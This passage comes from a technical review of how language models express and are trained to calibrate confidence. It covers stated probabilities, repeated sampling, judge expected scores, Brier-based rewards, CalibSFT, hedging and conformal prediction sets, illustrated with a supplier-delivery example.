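| One answer and its confidence | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| Two guesses | 0.178 | 0.734 | 0.186 | 0.705 |
| Every option | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.100 | 0.718 |

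On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's Brier score was 0.263 with the first prompt, worse than the 0.20 it would have got by always stating its own accuracy. With the third prompt, its score fell to 0.163. The small Qwen3-4B improved even more, from 0.426 to 0.247, but this was almost the same as the 0.248 it would have got by always stating its own accuracy. On open questions, it still did much worse than this baseline. The third prompt therefore removed much of the small model's overconfidence without making its confidence very informative.

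Much of the benefit comes from requiring the model's confidences to sum to 100%. When the researchers dropped that requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. Dividing the unconstrained numbers by their total lowered it to 0.109, better than with the requirement. On open questions the requirement worked better than division, with an ECE of 0.100 against 0.125. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had found that a model's separate confidences in four rival answers added up to 200% or more, a fault the requirement addresses.

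The method needs a manageable list of answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B was worse calibrated when it gave a distribution over answers than when it gave a single confidence (Jhang, 2026, *Hearsay or Fact?*). The supplier question suits the method better because "on time", "late" and "never" cover every outcome.

### Asking the same question again

Someone with only text access can also ask a question several times and count how often the most common answer appears, but the result is imprecise when there are few runs. If a model answers "yes" 62% of the time, the share of yeses in ten runs has a standard error of 15 percentage points, and reducing that to five takes about 100 runs.

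A larger problem is that agreement between runs measures how much the model's answers vary, which may have little to do with the evidence. If training has pushed the token probability of "yes" to 99%, ten runs will all answer "yes" about 90% of the time, even when the documents support only a 62% probability.

Repeated sampling works better when combined with stated confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With few samples, agreement among the samples was a worse guide to correctness than stated confidence. Combining the two measures from two samples raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average and beat either measure alone, even when that measure used many more samples. Adding more samples to the combination improved it little.

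Agreement between two samples sorts questions into only two groups, but it reveals when a model states 95% confidence in one answer and then 95% in a different one. The gain was largest in mathematics, where developers do much of their reasoning-model training, and smaller in science and the humanities. AUROC measures only ranking, so the result doesn't show that the combined number would be near 62% when it should be.

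### Several estimates from one prompt

A variation that takes less compute asks for several estimates in a single response. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) gives this example. Tomasz is 34, hikes most weekends and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. How likely is it that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club? Asked directly, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2%. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5% (weight 0.15), 1% (0.30), 2% (0.30), 3% (0.15) and 5% (0.10), for a weighted average of 1.925%.

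Asking for five weighted estimates made little difference there, but it does lead models to give fewer answers at the ends of the scale. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang tested this format on 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The share of extreme answers fell in all 15, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points.

Asking for five weighted estimates appears to correct polarization, but it could also weaken the response to evidence. Each test gave a model a short description and a conclusion, then added a sentence that made the conclusion more or less likely. The new sentence normally moved the estimate by 16 to 29 points in the right direction. With five weighted estimates, the movement shrank in most configurations, by as much as 13.7 points. The dataset records only which way each sentence should move the estimate, so it can't show whether the smaller movements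 were better or worse.

Jhang's November study included two kinds of problems with exact answers. One requires Bayes' rule. The other describes the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, which shouldn't change the answer. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four models, from the small Qwen3-8B to the much larger Nemotron 3.5 Super.

| Prompt | Bayes problems | Framing problems |
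|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic step by step, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for five estimates nearly eliminated the framing error but increased the Bayes error by about half. Also asking for weights made both errors larger than asking for five estimates alone. The request for weights itself seems to have changed the estimates that the models wrote, because using or ignoring the weights when averaging estimates from the same response changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

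A spread of estimates is also wrong when the evidence settles the matter. In another part of the study, the prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, which should be 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4. Across 45 tests Jhang specified in advance, the increase for gpt-oss-120b was the only effect clearly larger than the preset minimum worth caring about.

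Step-by-step arithmetic was the best method by far, but the prompts supplied every number it needed. A buyer can use it with a file that records 31 punctual deliveries out of 50, but not with only a few reassuring emails.

Unusual scales didn't help either. When models answered on a scale of 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, the share of answers that repeated a percentage from the question fell from 31% to under 1%, but the models' error on Bayes problems rose by 6.8 points.

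### A judge's expected score

When an interface returns token probabilities, there is no need to rely on a sampled verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls the sampled yes or no a "one-bit degradation" of the distribution behind it, and computes the probability of yes as

$$\frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}} + P_{\text{no}}},$$

where $P_{\text{yes}}$ is the total probability of all the tokens that express a yes, and $P_{\text{no}}$ is the total for those that express a no. The totals matter because "Yes" and "yes" are separate tokens. Some commercial interfaces return only the 20 most probable tokens, which is usually enough for yes or no but may leave out part of a 100-point scale.

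If an LLM judge rates two summaries from 1 to 5, the same approach gives each summary an expected score, which is the sum of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

| Summary | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.3 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 3.3 |

Greedy decoding gives both summaries a 4, but their expected scores differ by a full point because the judge puts most of its remaining probability on 5 for summary A and on 3 or lower for summary B.

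In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean of a judge's distribution over scores with its mode (the most likely score). They used pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, all now superseded. The mean picked the better response more often than the mode did in 92 of 120 comparisons.

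Most of that gain seems to come from breaking ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of the pairs in one benchmark, and each tie earned half a point. The mean score was higher for the right response in 72% of those ties, which should add about $0.17 \times (0.72 - 0.5)$, or 3.7 percentage points, to accuracy. The actual gain was 4.0 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. The mean therefore helps most when two responses are close, which is also when a forced verdict is least informative.

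### How written reasoning narrows the scores

Developers often have a judge explain its rating before giving it. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this narrowed the distribution of ratings in every setting they measured. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings of single responses fell from 0.103 to 0.039. The explanation commits the judge to a conclusion before it writes its score, much as a supplier model's reasoning trace can settle on "yes" before the answer.

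With less spread, the mean is closer to the mode, so using it helps less. When the judges scored responses and the researchers used the mean, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons. Without the explanation, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 72.7% to 79.3%. For GPT-4o the difference was much smaller, 87.4% against 88.0%.

Writing an explanation usually helped when a judge had to choose the better of two responses instead of scoring them. Without one, the accuracy of the small judge Prometheus 2 fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark, worse than guessing. Comparing two texts seems hard enough for a small model that the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of spread. A developer who wants graded scores can reasonably compromise by asking for the score first and the explanation afterwards, although the judge may then use the explanation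 only to justify the score.

### Other scores from inside a judge

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines expected scores with a finer scale. The judge rates a response out of 100, and the method converts the expected score back to a five-point scale. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs on which scores and direct comparisons disagreed fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. For direct comparisons, the method shows the judge the two responses in both orders and adds up its probabilities. This cut the share of inconsistent sets of comparisons, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, from 15.22% to 4.40%.

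Some of this improvement follows from how the researchers counted conflicts. They counted one if, for example, two responses both scored 4 but the judge preferred one in a direct comparison. Expected scores are rarely equal, so using them removes such conflicts even if it breaks ties no better than chance. The researchers also report that the judge picked the right response in direct comparisons more often, but that measure counts every tie as an error, so breaking ties at random would improve it too.

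The paper also proves that two different distributions can have the same most likely score but different expected scores, as summaries A and B do. Expected scores also lose information, since a judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both give an expected score of 3.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* that ties are common. When Llama 3 70B rated responses from 1 to 5, it scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in another 42.5%. Across repeated runs, even the most consistent of the 12 judges gave their usual score only 70% to 80% of the time.

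The researchers tried three replacements for ordinary ratings: the expected score, the probability of "yes" when the judge is asked whether a response is good, and a linear probe on the judge's activations. The first two picked the better response at least as often as ordinary ratings did, with average gains of up to 5 percentage points, even though random tie-breaking helped the ordinary ratings. Probes helped most when a model's token probabilities were poor.

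The probability of "yes" did much worse at matching human grades because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Such probabilities can still be used to rank responses, since 0.999 is higher than 0.998, but they can't show how much better one response is than another.

A newer test in *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these findings still hold for small judges. In most of the usable comparisons, the expected score had a higher rank correlation with human scores than the most likely score did. Each of the five scales tested, from 1–3 to 1–100, was the best in at least one of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

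Liu and colleagues also combined the distributions of six judges before computing a score. Weighting the judges differently for each item gave a rank correlation of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights. The advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant on the original ten tests, but it was across an expanded set of 16. Because the method multiplies the judges' probabilities, one judge that assigns a score a probability near zero can rule it out.

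### Rewarding honest confidence

With access to the weights, a developer can reward a model for its confidence as well as its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence $q$ and rewarded it with

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, as shown earlier, so the expected reward is

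$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average score is then $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. On the supplier question, "on time" at 62% scores 0.38 on average, "on time" at 95% scores 0.28, and "late" at 38% scores 0.14.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. Suppose the developer replaces the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one, which adds $\ln q$ after a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ after a wrong one. "On time" at an honest 62% then earns

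$$0.62 + 0.62\ln 0.62 + 0.38\ln 0.38 \approx -0.04.$$

An absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The Brier penalty prevents this because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to detect when the evidence was incomplete. Compared with right-or-wrong rewards alone, adding the Brier penalty reduced expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy changed little (from 63.0% to 62.1%).

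The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six datasets that the model had not trained on, ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before training. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers first had the model imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. That version had the best calibration, but its accuracy outside mathematics dropped significantly.

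### When confidence stays near a few values

The formula shows what the best response is, but a model in training can learn only from responses it actually produces. As reported earlier, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that small reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 0.5, and that a Brier-based reward improved Qwen3-8B's calibration without improving its discrimination. They also explain why. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model writes confidence value $i$, $u_i$ is the average reward for that value and $J$ is the average reward overall, the training signal for the value is

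$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

If a model writes "0.6" only once in a thousand responses, training does very little to reinforce that answer, however high its reward would be. After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The CalibSFT method gives the model examples of many confidence values before reward-based training starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The target confidence for an answer is halfway between its own score and the share of the 50 answers that are right. If 31 are right, that share is 0.62, so a right answer gets a target of 0.81 and a wrong one 0.31, and the average target is still 0.62. The researchers select equal numbers of examples for every target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise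 be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to state low confidence in wrong answers but doesn't learn to reproduce the reasoning behind them.

Preparing the model with CalibSFT lowered ECE under Damani's reward from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics, and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions that the model had not trained on. Four other confidence rewards also did better after CalibSFT. CalibSFT alone was not enough, since it slightly worsened the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones on the general questions.

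### Learning from repeated answers

Another way to avoid sparse feedback is to give the model a numerical target instead of marking it right or wrong. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. They used questions with known answers to convert this variation into a probability of error, then rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for stating a number close to that probability.

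| Training | ECE, trivia and search questions | ECE, school arithmetic | AUROC, trivia and search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 32.2% | 0.519 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 33.3% | 0.834 |
| Variation target | 7.2% | 3.2% | 0.815 |

The model had trained on trivia and search questions but not on arithmetic. Both rewards taught it to rank its answers about equally well, but only the variation target produced good calibration on arithmetic. The difference was large, but the evidence comes from one small model and one unfamiliar dataset.

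Cacioli's attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B from its own repeated answers shows how sensitive such training is to the choice of examples. The preregistered version failed because it left out the 893 of 2,000 questions that the model usually got wrong. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, and the plan required Cacioli to stop. The later version, which kept every question, reached an AUROC of 0.774. A control with the same confidence targets shuffled between questions reached only 0.501, so the model had learned more than a new format.

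Even that version had few examples with intermediate values to learn from, because the model's ten answers were all right or all wrong on 84.6% of the questions. This helps explain why the model learned to state only 5% or 95%. CalibSFT addresses this problem by using equal numbers of examples for every value.

### Training models to hedge in words

Training can also change the wording of answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each question and measured what share of the others did not contradict each one. They added a hedge to match that share, using a table based on how people interpret such words. "Possible" covers 40% to 55%, "likely" 55% to 70%, "very likely" 80% to 90% and "certain" anything above 90%. They then trained the model to write the hedged answers directly, so that users would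 not have to sample ten times.

The faithfulness score is 1 when the wording always matches the model's consistency and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B, a small open model, scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After training it scored 0.78, with similar results on two datasets it had not seen. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

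A faithful hedge describes the model's own answers, which may all be wrong. A model that names the same wrong film director ten times will learn to write "certain". When its answers vary widely, it may write that a particular person is "unlikely" to be the director, which is an honest but odd answer. A model with polarized answers to the supplier question would faithfully report the polarization.

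### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses records of past cases to replace a model's single verdict with a set of options. The set is guaranteed to include the right option at a chosen rate, such as 90%, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

Suppose a buyer has a model's probabilities for 99 past deliveries and knows how each turned out. The buyer scores each delivery as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The buyer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.70. For a new delivery, the set includes every outcome the model gives a probability of at least 0.30, which is 1 minus 0.70. A delivery with an 85% chance of being on time gets the set "on time". The supplier at 62% gets "on time or late".

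If the new delivery is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cutoff. In general,

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set, $Y$ is the actual outcome and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the buyer accepts. This is true even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model just produces larger or less useful sets.

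But the guarantee is an average over all deliveries, and it can be misleading about any one of them. Suppose that among 1,000 deliveries, 600 get a single outcome and 400 get "on time or late". The 400 sets that contain both outcomes can't be wrong. If the sets are right 90% of the time overall, all 100 errors must fall among the 600 single outcomes, so those are right only 83% of the time. A buyer who sees "on time" and assumes it has a 90% chance of being right is overconfident, even though the method meets its guarantee.

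Errors can also concentrate among particular suppliers. If the sets are always right for the 80% of deliveries that come from reliable suppliers, they can be wrong for half of the rest and still meet the 90% guarantee. The guarantee no longer applies if a new supplier, a strike or an update to the model makes past deliveries a poor guide to future ones.

A conformal set differs from a response set, which lists the labels a rater considers reasonable. A conformal set also doesn't show which outcome is more likely. A buyer who sees "on time or late" knows not to trust a one-word answer, but the hospital and the shop still need the 62%.

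### A report that includes the threshold

The results of these methods can be presented in a short report with four parts. The table uses this format for the supplier question, with the hospital and the shop from the earlier example.

| Part | Hospital | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | 31 of the supplier's last 50 deliveries were on time, and nothing in the file sets this one apart | The same |
| Probability | On time 62%, late 38% | The same |
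| Threshold | Order a reserve if lateness is more than 10% likely | Order a reserve if lateness is more than 50% likely |
| Recommendation | Order the reserve | Don't order it |

The first two parts depend only on the evidence, so they are the same for both buyers. A reader can also tell from the count of 50 deliveries how much one new delivery should change the estimate.

The basis comes first so that the model can use it when it writes the probability. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses the same order for a judge, which must give a reason of at most 300 characters and then a probability. The evidence on this order is mixed. Step-by-step arithmetic greatly reduced errors in Jhang's study, but explanations narrowed the distribution of judges' scores in Wang, Zhang and Choi's study. Giving the basis first probably works best when the evidence can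 be counted. The length limit is sensible because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors.

Wang, Ma and Liu's results support asking for a probability for every outcome, though those results come from questions with one right answer, not forecasts. A developer should still check the probabilities against past deliveries.

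A program should calculate the threshold from costs that the buyer enters, because the arithmetic is simple and models are unreliable at this step. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested hardly ever abstained, even when the prompt stated a large penalty for errors. The program can also compare the two numbers and write the recommendation, so that a model's habit of saying yes does not affect it.

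Researchers have tested several of these parts separately, but nobody appears to have tested all four together on people for whom errors have different consequences. In the trials by Cohen and colleagues, adding probabilities to an AI's answer hardly changed people's accuracy. Those participants had no threshold to compare the probabilities with, and it is still unknown whether supplying one would help.
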